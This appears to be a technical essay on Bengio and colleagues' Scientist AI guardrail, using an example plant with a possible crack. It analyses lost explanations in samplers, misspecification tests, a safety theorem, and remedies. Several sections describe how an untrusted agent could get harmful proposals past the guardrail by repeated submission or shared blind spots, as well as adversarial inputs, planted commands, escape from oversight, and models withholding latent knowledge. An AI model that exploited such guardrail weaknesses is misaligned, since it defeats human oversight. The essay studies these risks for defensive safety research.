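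Another test uses pairs of factual and attributed statements, such as "the joint has a crack" and "an inspector wrote that the joint has a crack". Suppose the joint has a 1.8% chance of a crack, and inspectors report a third of cracks and never report one by mistake. The factual statement should then get 1.8% and the attributed one 0.6%. A Predictor that gives both 0.6% may have learned what people write about cracks instead of how often cracks occur. Bengio and colleagues particularly want to test factual statements on subjects where the training data consist mostly of people's claims. Such tests could reveal misallocated weight on dangers that people seldom report.

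Finally, developers can inspect the Explainer's samples, which is the most direct test for lost support in the Explainer. They can notice that cracks never appear there, but only if they have already thought of cracks.

### When the truth is outside every explanation considered

All these tests assume that the crack is on the list of possible explanations, even if the sampler has lost it. Sometimes the true explanation isn't on the list. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) gives the standard terms. A problem is *M-closed* if the true model is on the list, *M-complete* if the true model exists but isn't on the list, and *M-open* if it isn't on the list and nobody can write it down, for lack of time, knowledge or computing power.

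Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one correct model is available. They argue this is reasonable because their models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. This makes it more plausible that some program describes the crack, though a real search would examine very few of the possible programs.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that in practice the list of explanations never includes the whole truth, and Bayes' rule can't add what is missing. They also don't think that adding "none of the above" is a small technical fix. Suppose this option replaces the crack in the plant example and has the same prior of 0.005. Its posterior is 0.5% if an unknown cause produces the odd reading 10% of the time, but 4.4% if it always does. Nobody can say which figure is right without a description of the cause.

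A tester can look for a missing explanation by checking whether the fitted model could have produced the actual data. In a *posterior predictive check*, the tester draws explanations from the posterior, simulates a new dataset from each and compares the simulations with the real data using a summary T, such as the number of odd readings. The tester then calculates how often the simulated T is at least as large as the real one.

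Suppose the plant has a crack, but cracks aren't on the list of explanations. Of 50 independent readings, 20 are odd, which is typical for a crack. Bayes' rule gives the worn part a probability above 99.9%, because it fits the readings better than a glitch does, and the system reports an accident risk of about 0.2%. But a worn part would produce only about 10 odd readings, and 20 or more would occur in about one in 1,100 simulations of a worn part. The check shows that something is wrong with the list, even though nobody has thought of a crack. It would work equally well if the crack were on the list but the sampler had lost it.

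After a single odd reading, the check is almost useless because the model gives nearly the same chance of another odd reading whether it omits the crack (11.7%) or includes it (12.3%). *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (2021) makes the general point that an incorrect model can pass every predictive check when the test data are limited. Passing a check is good evidence for a model only if a wrong model would probably have failed.

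*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) says there is no general way to choose checks, but recommends ones that are likely to fail if the model would mislead people about the questions they care about most. For the plant, that means checking the pattern of readings before accidents as well as the overall fit. None of these checks can detect a cause that has left no trace in the data.

A failed check also doesn't identify the missing explanation, and *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that it may offer little guidance on how to build a better model. A failed check can still be valuable before a better model exists. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of Newtonian physics, which scientists knew had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. In their own work, a model of American voting assumed that income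 affected votes equally in every state. Graphs showed that the model didn't fit, and a revised model showed a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states than in rich ones.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | Misallocated weight, if the rare draws occur | Lost support |
| Comparing totals | Lost support | Misallocated weight, and anything missing from the reference total |
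| Search for peaks | Both kinds of loss | Peaks that the search doesn't reach |
| Paraphrase and translation | Weights that change with the wording | The same error in every wording |
| Contradiction and entailment | Weights that conflict | Errors that are consistent |
| Factual and attributed pairs | Weights that follow what people write instead of the facts | Causes with too little weight in both forms |
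| Inspecting the Explainer's samples | Lost support for causes the reader knows | Causes the reader hasn't thought of |
| Posterior predictive check | A list of explanations that fits the data badly | Causes that hardly affect the data |

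## Can the errors be exploited, or add up to deception?

People or AI agents can exploit a guardrail's errors by submitting many proposals until one gets through, even if the errors are random. For the system itself to deceive, its errors would have to combine to make a particular harm possible. Bengio and colleagues argue that training will almost never produce a Predictor like that. Their argument is strongest for harms that require many separate errors, and much weaker where a shared blind spot can cause thousands of matching errors without any intent.

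### Scattered errors and selected errors

Rare, random errors do little damage. Suppose an exact guardrail would stop the plant for an inspection after every odd reading, which cuts the accident risk from 0.94% to 0.1%. Ten thousand odd readings would then lead to about 10 accidents. A guardrail that wrongly let the plant keep running after a random 20 of these readings (0.2%) would add about 0.17 accidents.

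The same error rate is much more dangerous when somebody is trying to get harmful proposals past the guardrail. Suppose an untrusted AI agent submits 1,000 different harmful proposals, and the guardrail has a 0.2% chance of wrongly clearing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. With a tenth of the error rate, that chance would fall to about 18%, but the agent could bring it back to 86% by submitting ten times as many proposals.

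This can happen even if the guardrail's errors are as often too high as too low. With a limit of 0.1%, a proposal with a true risk of 0.94% passes if the estimate is too low by at least 2.25 in log-odds. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.78, typically a factor of about two either way, 0.2% of such proposals pass. Among 1,000 of them, the lowest estimate would typically be about 0.075%. Somebody who always picks the proposal with the lowest estimate will therefore tend to pick one whose risk is underestimated.

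Systematic errors are easier to exploit than random ones. If the errors are independent, an agent that has got one proposal through still has only a 0.2% chance with the next. But if the guardrail clears every proposal whose danger comes from a crack, one success reveals a kind of proposal that always works. Adding a second guardrail whose errors are independent of the first's would cut the chance that any of the 1,000 proposals passes both to 0.4%, but adding one with the same blind spot would not help.

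### Inputs chosen to mislead a network

Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, measured how far deliberately chosen changes in the data can shift a learned posterior. They tested neural posterior estimation, the amortized method that outputs a posterior directly, on six problems, including an epidemic, a nerve cell and images of handwritten digits. They trained the networks on 100,000 simulations, then altered 10,000 new observations. Some alterations were random, and others were chosen to change the network's posterior as much as possible. Both kinds were the same size, between 0.1 and 2 times the typical spread of the simulated data.

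On every problem except a simple linear one, the chosen alterations changed the posterior several orders of magnitude more than the random ones did, as measured by KL divergence. Under the larger alterations, the networks assigned high probability to wrong values.

A changed posterior can be correct, since different data can justify a different conclusion. Gloeckler and colleagues therefore simulated new data from the altered posteriors. The results matched neither the original observations nor the altered ones, so the altered posteriors were wrong. The most exploitable observations differed between networks trained on the same simulator, which suggests that much of the weakness came from the individual network. Some of these observations came from regions with plenty of training data. Averaging several networks barely helped.

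Their defence penalizes a network during training if its posterior changes sharply when the data change slightly. This made the networks much more robust, about as much as two existing defences did, but added less training time. For one type of network, the average rose from 60 seconds to 250, compared with 770 and 2,790 for the existing defences. The method also worked on a simulated crab nerve circuit with 31 unknowns.

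The defence also broadened the posteriors, and a very strong penalty makes a network return the prior regardless of the data. Like other conservative training methods, the defence could therefore make the plant look safer than it is after an odd reading.

Better Bayesian inference does not automatically protect a model from attack. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found that Bayesian neural networks remained highly vulnerable even when trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that often serves as a reference for faster ones.

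Some networks resist small alterations to their input. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) found that such alterations could barely change the output of DINGO, a network that interprets signals from colliding black holes, partly because its first layer starts from patterns found in clean signals and so filters out most other changes. One input did mislead the network, but importance weights revealed the failure because the effective sample size was only 0.006% of the number of draws. This check requires a likelihood that researchers can calculate, and it can't reveal lost support.

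Recent work mostly concerns corrupted or unfamiliar data, which can arise without an attacker. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) proves that a small amount of corrupted data can have an unlimited effect on posteriors from neural likelihood estimation, a related method, and offers an amortized alternative with robustness guarantees. In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) leave the trained network unchanged and adjust the summary it receives of each new observation. They report substantial gains over earlier robust methods with little extra overhead.

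These experiments altered numbers, but the Predictor's input is sentences. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to give it some protection. If somebody plants the sentence "the joint has no crack" in a maintenance log, the system records only that somebody wrote it, and the claim being true is just one possible explanation of why they did. The system would also treat a command hidden in a document as somebody's words, not as an instruction to obey. Bengio and colleagues concede that this does not rule out attacks on the training data as a whole or on the contextualization step. Contextualization also does nothing about an agent that keeps submitting proposals. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that developers would need to design agents that do not exploit weaknesses in the guardrail.

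### What counts as a dangerous Predictor

The safety theorem from Bengio and colleagues concerns a different threat, a Predictor whose own errors make a harmful event H more likely. The designers specify H, for example that the system has escaped human oversight. They then compare two policies, using the Predictor Q behind its guardrail and withholding every answer. The remaining risk is

a(Q) = log-odds of H when using Q − log-odds of H when withholding everything

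where a negative result counts as zero. Both probabilities come from the exact posterior, not from Q. A Predictor is *dangerous* if a(Q) is above a limit that the designers set. If withholding every answer would leave a 0.1% risk of an accident and using the Predictor would raise it to 0.94%, then a(Q) is 2.25. That Predictor is dangerous at any limit below 2.25, whatever the reason for its errors.

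The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, so that each band contains Predictors with about the same overall error. It then uses two numbers. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within any band. At every step of training,

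probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times what it was before, and the average over all bands can't exceed the largest value in any band. Showing that the product of R_shell and C_bad is small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

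### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many matching errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 healthy users to cause them severe harm. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. Bengio made a similar comparison with Go in the 2025 talk. If one move in 100 keeps a player winning, a player moving at random has a 10^−200 chance of making 100 good moves in a row.

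The chatbot figures are only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. An appendix to the paper gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose all the Predictors in a band are equally far from the posterior, with errors spread in random directions over a million questions, 10,000 of which matter for the harm. On average, 1% of a Predictor's squared error will fall on those 10,000. If causing the harm takes 2%, the appendix's formula gives a fraction of dangerous Predictors below about 10^−849. Small departures from the average are extremely rare with so many questions.

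Bengio and colleagues also suggest a test that could refute the claim but not confirm it. Developers could train many networks from different random starts, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim. Measuring R_shell itself is harder because it refers to untrained networks. A random network almost never has a low loss, so testers can't just sample random networks from the loss bands where trained networks end up.

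### Training without rewards for consequences

The argument that C_bad is small depends on how the Predictor learns. Reinforcement learning can favour dangerous systems if they earn more reward, but the proposed training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. Developers are also not allowed to choose between saved versions based on their results in use. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of an action, because that is a question about the world.

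Formally, the rule is that training must work the same way if we swap futures that the prior treats as equally likely. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences its direction. Swapping left and right doesn't change the prior. A Predictor that respects this symmetry and pushes the marker right at position 3 must push it left equally hard at position −3, so it can't steer the marker to position 5 from every starting point. It could still steer the marker to zero, which the swap leaves in place, so the rule excludes only some kinds of steering.

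Because training doesn't reward causing harm, it could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident, for instance if they were easier to reach. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether features such as the size of the gradient predict which of several equally accurate networks are dangerous.

Releasing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. An online critic of the earlier proposal objected that a system that ignored this effect would be describing a world without itself in it. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates what would happen if the system released a given number, and a separate program looks for a number that would still be right after its release. Sometimes no such number exists. Suppose operators inspect the plant whenever the reported risk is above 0.5%. A report of 0.94% triggers an inspection that cuts the risk to 0.1%, while a report of 0.1% triggers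 no inspection and leaves the risk at 0.94%. The fallback is to release the number closest to the risk that would follow its release. Here that number is just above 0.5%, which is five times the risk after the inspection it triggers.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only harm from the Predictor's own misalignment. It excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also excludes adversarial queries, deliberate misuse, a rigged prior or dataset, and interactions between several Predictors.

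The theorem also does not cover dangers that the exact posterior misses, because a(Q) uses that posterior to measure risk. A Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly can therefore satisfy the theorem even if the prior gives cracks far too low a probability.

Even a guardrail that uses the exact posterior could let small risks add up. If each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the guardrail's threshold is 0.2, every answer passes. If the effects add, thirty answers raise the log-odds by 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must separately check or assume that the whole series is safe, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers.

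### A shared blind spot

If an Explainer never proposes structural damage in questions about beams, pipes or tanks, and the Predictor's fast answers don't account for it either, the system will underestimate the risk on many questions for the same reason. If the guardrail released its answer after each of the plant's 10,000 unusual readings, about 94 accidents would follow instead of 10.

These errors are honest but coordinated. By the paper's definition, the Predictor is dangerous if the errors raise the risk of H enough. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a Predictor systematically misunderstands language in a way that makes H more likely. They agree that it would be dangerous, and reply that such Predictors must be rare in each band and that training must not favour them, but those are the assumptions in doubt.

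In the chatbot calculation, for example, if 1% of the Predictors in a band share a blind spot that causes all 10,000 errors, the dangerous fraction is at least 1%, not 10^−20,000. The argument from rarity works when a harm requires many independent errors, but a shared blind spot can cause all of them together.

According to the appendix, dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors lie in "flat" directions, where a Predictor can change a lot without much increase in its loss. In the geometric example, the bound would give no protection if such errors raised the typical share of error on the harmful questions from 1% to 2%.

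Overlooking the crack adds almost as little to the training loss. If the loss is forward KL, reporting an accident risk of 0.043% instead of 0.94% adds about 0.02 nats on that question. The paper requires training to give safety questions a meaningful weight. Suppose they make up 10% of training, and overlooking structural damage causes an error this large on 1% of them. The average loss then rises by only 0.00002 nats. The actual training signal might be even weaker, since a consistency check can't detect the error if it also leaves out the possibility of a crack.

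C_bad may not be small either. Samplers that learn from their own draws tend to lose unlikely explanations, even without any reward for the consequences. If the Explainer or the Predictor learns in a similar way, training could make blind spots more common even though nothing in it favours harm.

Still, a blind spot is not directed at a goal and does not adapt when people change their plans, so it is unlikely to produce a harm that requires sustained steering, such as an escape from human oversight. The theorem's argument seems fairly convincing for harms like that, but it offers little reassurance about an accident that requires only a crack and a missed warning. An agent that searches for weaknesses could also use the blind spot to pursue a goal, and the theorem does not cover adversarial queries.

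Developers could test this on artificial plants. If 5 of 20 networks lost the crack after training and were dangerous as a result, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be roughly 25%, so the product of C_bad and R_shell could not be tiny for that kind of harm.

### When a model knows what it does not say

A network might also detect a crack without reporting it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem, *eliciting latent knowledge*, in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. A model's answers may not match what it has learned, and developers may have no correct answers to train it on when nobody observed the facts.

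Suppose 20 of the plant's last 50 readings were odd, and the network correctly predicts that about 40% of future readings will be odd. Only a crack produces odd readings that often. If the network reports a near-zero probability of a crack, its other predictions depend on something it has not reported. A network that no longer represented the possibility of a crack would predict only about 20%.

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer. The system uses ordinary sentences to name both its observations and the possible hidden causes, so people can ask directly whether there is a crack. Because training penalizes conflicting probabilities, it should also discourage explanations that sound plausible but don't support the answer. In the example, training could detect the conflict between the 40% forecast and the near-zero probability of a crack if it compares the two.

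They concede that the problem is not fully solved. The network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words, or contain a hidden process that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such a process would have to show up in the explanations or sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, which is rare according to the theorem. Epistemic caution, their guarantee against confident mistakes, also allows a Predictor to hold beliefs it doesn't report.

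An online critic of the 2025 proposal doubted that anyone could build a formal language that maps reliably onto reality. The 2026 design uses natural language instead, but words can also come to mean something different inside the network. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this possibility and said he could not completely rule it out. He suggested tests that compare how the system and an ordinary language model use words. These tests might miss an error that both models share.

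In the same talk, Bengio argued that safety does not require a full solution. With enough data and computing power, the system might withhold information, but people could trust it when it was confident. If it was not confident that the probability of harm was below a threshold, the guardrail would block the action.

This works only if missing knowledge makes the system uncertain. A network that has lost the information about the crack, or does not use its information about cracks when answering, can assign high confidence to a figure that is far too low.

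## What can keep or recover unlikely explanations?

The best-supported remedy is to train a sampler on explanations it would rarely or never draw on its own. On artificial targets, this recovered much of what samplers had lost, but the gains were slight on the task that most resembles explaining evidence. Reweighting samples when answering can correct for an explanation being drawn too rarely, but it can't restore one that is never drawn. Safety margins can cover some of the remaining error, but a wide margin also blocks harmless answers.

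### A second network that looks for the first one's errors

A GFlowNet that trains on its own draws can miss even a likely object if the path to it is long. In *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, Malek, Laajil and colleagues (2026) showed this with a chain of 100 positions. At each position, the network either stops or moves on. Stopping at the first or last position scores 101 and stopping anywhere else scores 1, so an exact sampler would end at the last position 34% of the time. An untrained network that moves on half the time reaches it with probability about 10^−30. Training then makes the network stop at the first position more often, so the last becomes harder to reach. The network reached the last position only after about 190,000 paths, presumably because training had by then made it less likely to stop in the middle.

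Their remedy is to train a second GFlowNet alongside the first. The second network's score for an object is

R(x) + λ × L(x)

where R(x) is the ordinary score, L(x) is the first network's loss on the object and λ sets how much the loss counts. The first network trains on a mixture of its own draws and the second network's draws.

Suppose the plant's sampler gives the crack a probability of one in a million. Its loss is then about 96 on the crack and close to zero on the other two explanations. With λ at 0.001, the crack's score for the second network rises from 0.002 to 0.098, so that network should draw the crack 47% of the time. If half the training draws come from the second network, the crack makes up about 24% of all training draws. This would lower the coverage ratio in Hu, Chen and colleagues' bound from 500,000 to about 2. As the first network learns about the crack, its loss on the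 crack falls and the second network shifts toward explanations where the first still has errors.

Kim, Choi and colleagues had proposed a more complex version in *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers* (2025). Their second network, the Teacher, counts a loss 20 times as heavily when the first network draws an object too rarely as when it draws one too often. The Teacher's score also includes the ordinary score raised to a power, which steers it towards high-scoring objects. This could steer it away from the crack, whose score is 45 times lower than the glitch's.

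A simpler approach is to store earlier draws and replay those with a high loss, but this only helps with objects that have already been drawn. The Teacher can generalize from the errors it was trained on to objects that neither network has drawn. On a target with 25 clusters of points, training on the sampler's own draws left a forward KL divergence of 18.3 nats, measured over whole paths. Replay reduced this to 1.8 nats, and the Teacher reduced it to 0.1.

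Kim and colleagues also used grids where low-scoring squares surround the high-scoring ones. On a 256 by 256 grid, the Teacher raised the average number of high-scoring squares found from 734 to 2,453 and cut the distance from the target distribution by almost half. On a four-dimensional grid with about a million positions, the number rose from 17 to 247, but the distance barely changed. A sampler can therefore find many more objects and still give them the wrong probabilities.

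On three smaller grids, Malek and colleagues got slightly lower errors than the Teacher did, but the differences were within the variation between runs. Their most striking result came from sequences of brackets, where the network had to learn which sequences are properly balanced. For sequences of 48 brackets, ordinary training produced 54 different balanced sequences in 16,000 draws, and the total probability it gave to balanced sequences was wrong by 0.99. Training with the second network produced 7,553 different balanced sequences, and the error was 0.05. But ordinary training failed at length 16 and did well at length 24, where it produced about twice as many different sequences as training with the second network did. A developer therefore can't assume that a sampler is safe because it handled a similar or harder problem.

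The test most similar to explaining evidence was learning causal diagrams from data. With 13 variables, the sampled diagrams differed from the true one by an average of 63.0 arrows with the second network and 64.2 without it. The standard deviations were 4.5 and 3.1, so this is very little evidence of an improvement. The method also takes extra computation, because it trains two networks and calculates the first one's loss on the second one's samples.

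### Sequential Monte Carlo and reweighted replay

Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, look for missing objects with sequential Monte Carlo. A learned sampler builds thousands of objects in parallel, step by step. A second learned function estimates how much of the target probability each partly built object could lead to. Every few steps, the program weights each object by comparing this estimate with the probability that the sampler gave it. If the weights have become too uneven, the program copies objects that the sampler gave too little probability and drops ones that it gave too much. The sampler then trains on the finished objects.

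The method also stores past draws and replays them in proportion to their importance weights. Suppose the memory holds 200,000 draws from the plant's sampler, including a crack that had a one in a million chance of being drawn. If the crack has a weight of 2,000 and every other draw has a weight of 0.109, the crack would make up 8.4% of the replayed draws. Choi and colleagues flatten the weights when a few draws dominate, because such uneven weights can make training unstable. Their usual setting would reduce the crack's share to about 1%, which is still roughly 2,000 times what it would be if all stored draws were equally likely to be replayed.

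One of their targets had 40 equally likely clusters, so each held 2.5% of the probability, slightly more than the crack's 1.8%. The three methods that trained only on their own draws ended up covering only part of the target. The table gives both divergences in nats, measured over whole paths and calculated from the published bounds. Its first row is for trajectory balance.

| Training | Forward KL, 2 dimensions | Reverse KL, 2 dimensions | Forward KL, 5 dimensions | Reverse KL, 5 dimensions |
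|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own draws only | 273 | 2.3 | 3,157 | 5.2 |
| With reweighted replay | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1,183 | 4.5 |
| With sequential Monte Carlo | 1.1 | 1.6 | 30 | 10.6 |
| With both | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 11.5 |

In five dimensions, using both additions cut forward KL by a factor of more than 1,000 but doubled reverse KL. A developer who judged the samplers by reverse KL would have chosen one that had lost most of the clusters. The replay weights also mattered. With sequential Monte Carlo and a memory that favoured high-scoring draws, forward KL in five dimensions was still about 3,000 nats.

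The additions did not help in every case. On a funnel-shaped target, sequential Monte Carlo alone raised forward KL, while replay alone lowered it. On a molecule of 22 atoms, training without a memory failed with numerical errors. Using both additions made training possible, but the sum of forward and reverse KL was still about 14 nats. Sequential Monte Carlo also needed many more score calculations, so Choi and colleagues ran a third as many rounds of training with it on the molecule.

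Four tasks used short chemical or genetic sequences, which resemble sentences more than clusters of points do. Choi and colleagues tested only the replay method on these, and it lowered forward KL by between 0.001 and 1.2 nats. The samplers had not collapsed as badly, so there was less to recover. None of these three papers tested explanations written in words.

### Reworking doubtful answers

After training, developers can use importance weights to correct for explanations a sampler draws too rarely, but not for ones it never draws. For language models, mixing several instructions or combining a sampler with the original model can widen the range of explanations drawn, but neither guarantees that a particular explanation will appear.

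Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, combine a fast learned posterior with slower methods:

1. The network produces a posterior for the data. The program accepts it unless the data are more unusual than 95% of the training data.
2. For unusual data, the program reweights the network's draws and smooths the largest weights, so that a few lucky draws don't dominate. It accepts the result if the weights are not too uneven to trust.
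3. Otherwise, it runs Markov chain Monte Carlo with 2,048 chains that start from the network's draws, and accepts the result if the chains agree closely with each other.

They tried this on four problems. One was to infer the parameters of a distribution of extreme values, and another was a regression with yes-or-no outcomes. The other two used records of mice judging what they saw and of people making quick decisions.

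| Problem | Datasets | Accepted at step 1 | Accepted at step 2 | Accepted at step 3 | No accepted answer | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 5 times |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 120 times |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 60 times |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 15 times |

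The whole set took about half a day, compared with an estimated ten days for running Markov chain Monte Carlo on every dataset. When Li and colleagues compared samples of the results with carefully computed posteriors, most of the accepted answers were good. But the first step sometimes accepted a poor posterior, because it tests only whether the data are unusual.

The plant's faulty sampler would pass this step. One simulated reading in nine is odd, so an odd reading doesn't count as unusual data. For high-stakes uses, Li and colleagues suggest sending every case to the second step. A sampler that never draws the crack would pass that step too, because its remaining draws all have equal weights. The case would then never reach the third step, which might have found the crack.

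Even at the third step, no chain would start from the crack, so if cracks were hard to reach from the other explanations, all the chains could miss them and still agree. Starting some chains at random points would reduce this risk. In tests on 20 difficult datasets per problem, random starts delayed agreement on two of the four problems but made little difference by the end on the other two.

The workflow also needs a likelihood that a program can calculate. In Scientist AI, the Predictor would have to supply it, so the slower methods would approach the Predictor's own probabilities, including any mistakes in them.

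### Drawing dangerous explanations more often

A system can also choose its draws according to how much each explanation could change the answer. Suppose it draws the crack half the time and divides the other half between the glitch and the worn part in their usual proportions. It then multiplies the accident probability under each draw by the draw's importance weight and averages the results:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [p(Hᵢ) / q(Hᵢ)] × a(Hᵢ)

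The weight is 0.018 / 0.5 = 0.036 for the crack and 0.982 / 0.5 = 1.964 for the other two. Each crack draw contributes 0.036 × 0.5, or 1.8%, each worn-part draw 0.39% and each glitch draw 0.02%. The average of these, in the proportions in which the system draws them, is 0.94%, the exact answer. The estimate is unbiased (right on average) because the weights cancel the extra crack draws.

The estimate also varies much less between runs. The table compares the two ways of drawing, with 20 draws each, and gives standard errors in percentage points.

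| | Draws from the posterior | Crack drawn half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no crack in 20 draws | 70% | about one in a million |
| Error in the accident risk | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| Error in the probability of a glitch | 8.8 | 22 |

Ordinary sampling would need about 1,200 draws to estimate the accident risk as accurately as the new method does. But the new method makes the estimate for the glitch worse, so the system should choose its draws separately for each question.

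In 2024, Bengio suggested going further and drawing explanations as if the accident had already happened. Every draw would then contribute exactly 0.94%, so a single draw would be enough. But calculating the weights would require knowing the 0.94% in advance, whereas drawing the crack half the time requires only a rough idea of which explanations are dangerous.

This method removes the noise from having few draws, but doesn't correct errors in the weights, which come from the Predictor. The system also can't draw cracks more often until it has learned that they are possible. An Explainer trained on accident reports as well as ordinary records would be much more likely to learn this, because cracks are present in 90% of the simulated accidents but only 0.5% of simulated plants.

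Favouring dangerous explanations when answering a question seems compatible with the ban on training the Predictor with rewards for consequences, because the system would use predicted harm only to decide which explanations to examine. Bengio and colleagues already allow the code around the Predictor to use predicted consequences through explicit criteria that people can audit.

### Considering whether each claim is true

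LawZero's design ensures that some explanations are not left out. Whenever somebody has asserted a claim, the Explainer must include "the claim is true" among the statements it considers, along with any others it proposes.

The rule also applies during training, mainly to teach the Predictor about facts in subjects where the data consist mostly of people's claims. The Predictor assigns a probability to each claim's truth, and training adjusts that probability according to how well it helps to explain the records. One fact can help to explain many documents, as a crack could account for an inspector's note, a repair order and an insurance claim. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect training to favour explanations based on facts over imitation of what people write.

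Including a claim does not mean believing it, so a false claim need not do much harm. Even a false reassurance can be useful. If somebody writes "the joint has no crack", the system has to consider whether that is true, and so has to consider that there may be a crack. The Predictor could still give that possibility too little weight.

The rule does nothing when nobody has made the claim. If inspectors report only a third of cracks, the Explainer may have no record that forces it to consider the other two-thirds. An engineering manual that says "cracks can cause odd readings" would not help, because the rule would make the system consider whether that general statement is true, but not whether this particular joint has a crack.

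Developers could extend the rule by attaching a standard list of hazards to every safety question and requiring the Explainer to consider each one. This would have helped the operator who asked about an accident without mentioning cracks. Each item would require extra computation, and the list would still leave out hazards that nobody has described.

### What caution costs

When approximation error may be large, Bengio and colleagues would rely on safety margins and abstention. If the guardrail withholds an answer, the system returns a "no prediction" symbol, which can trigger a safe fallback such as stopping the plant. They don't measure how often this would happen, but a margin that leads to stopping the plant can be expensive.

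Suppose the guardrail's limit is 0.5%. The exact accident risk is 0.94% after an odd reading and 0.19% after a normal one. With exact estimates and no margin, the guardrail stops the plant only after odd readings, which make up 11% of all readings. A network that has lost the crack explanation estimates the risk at 0.043% after an odd reading, so the guardrail needs a margin of at least 0.46 percentage points to stop the plant. If the network has not lost that explanation, the same margin raises the estimate after a normal reading to 0.65%, and the plant stops after every reading. A margin of 0.3 points would avoid those extra stops, but it would not stop the plant after an odd reading if the network had lost the explanation.

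Acting on the highest estimate among the plausible theories would reduce the system's usefulness even more when an improbable theory raises a false alarm. Abstaining only in doubtful cases should preserve more of that usefulness, provided the doubt can be detected. Developers could train several networks from different random starts and treat a large disagreement as a warning. If one network gave 0.94% and another 0.043%, the system could refer the case to a slower method or an engineer before withholding the answer.

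If each of five networks independently had a 50% chance of losing the crack, all five would lose it 3% of the time. But the usual training makes such losses likely. If the chance were 90%, all five would lose the crack and agree on the wrong answer 59% of the time. Training that makes each network less likely to lose the crack would therefore also make disagreement between networks a more reliable warning.
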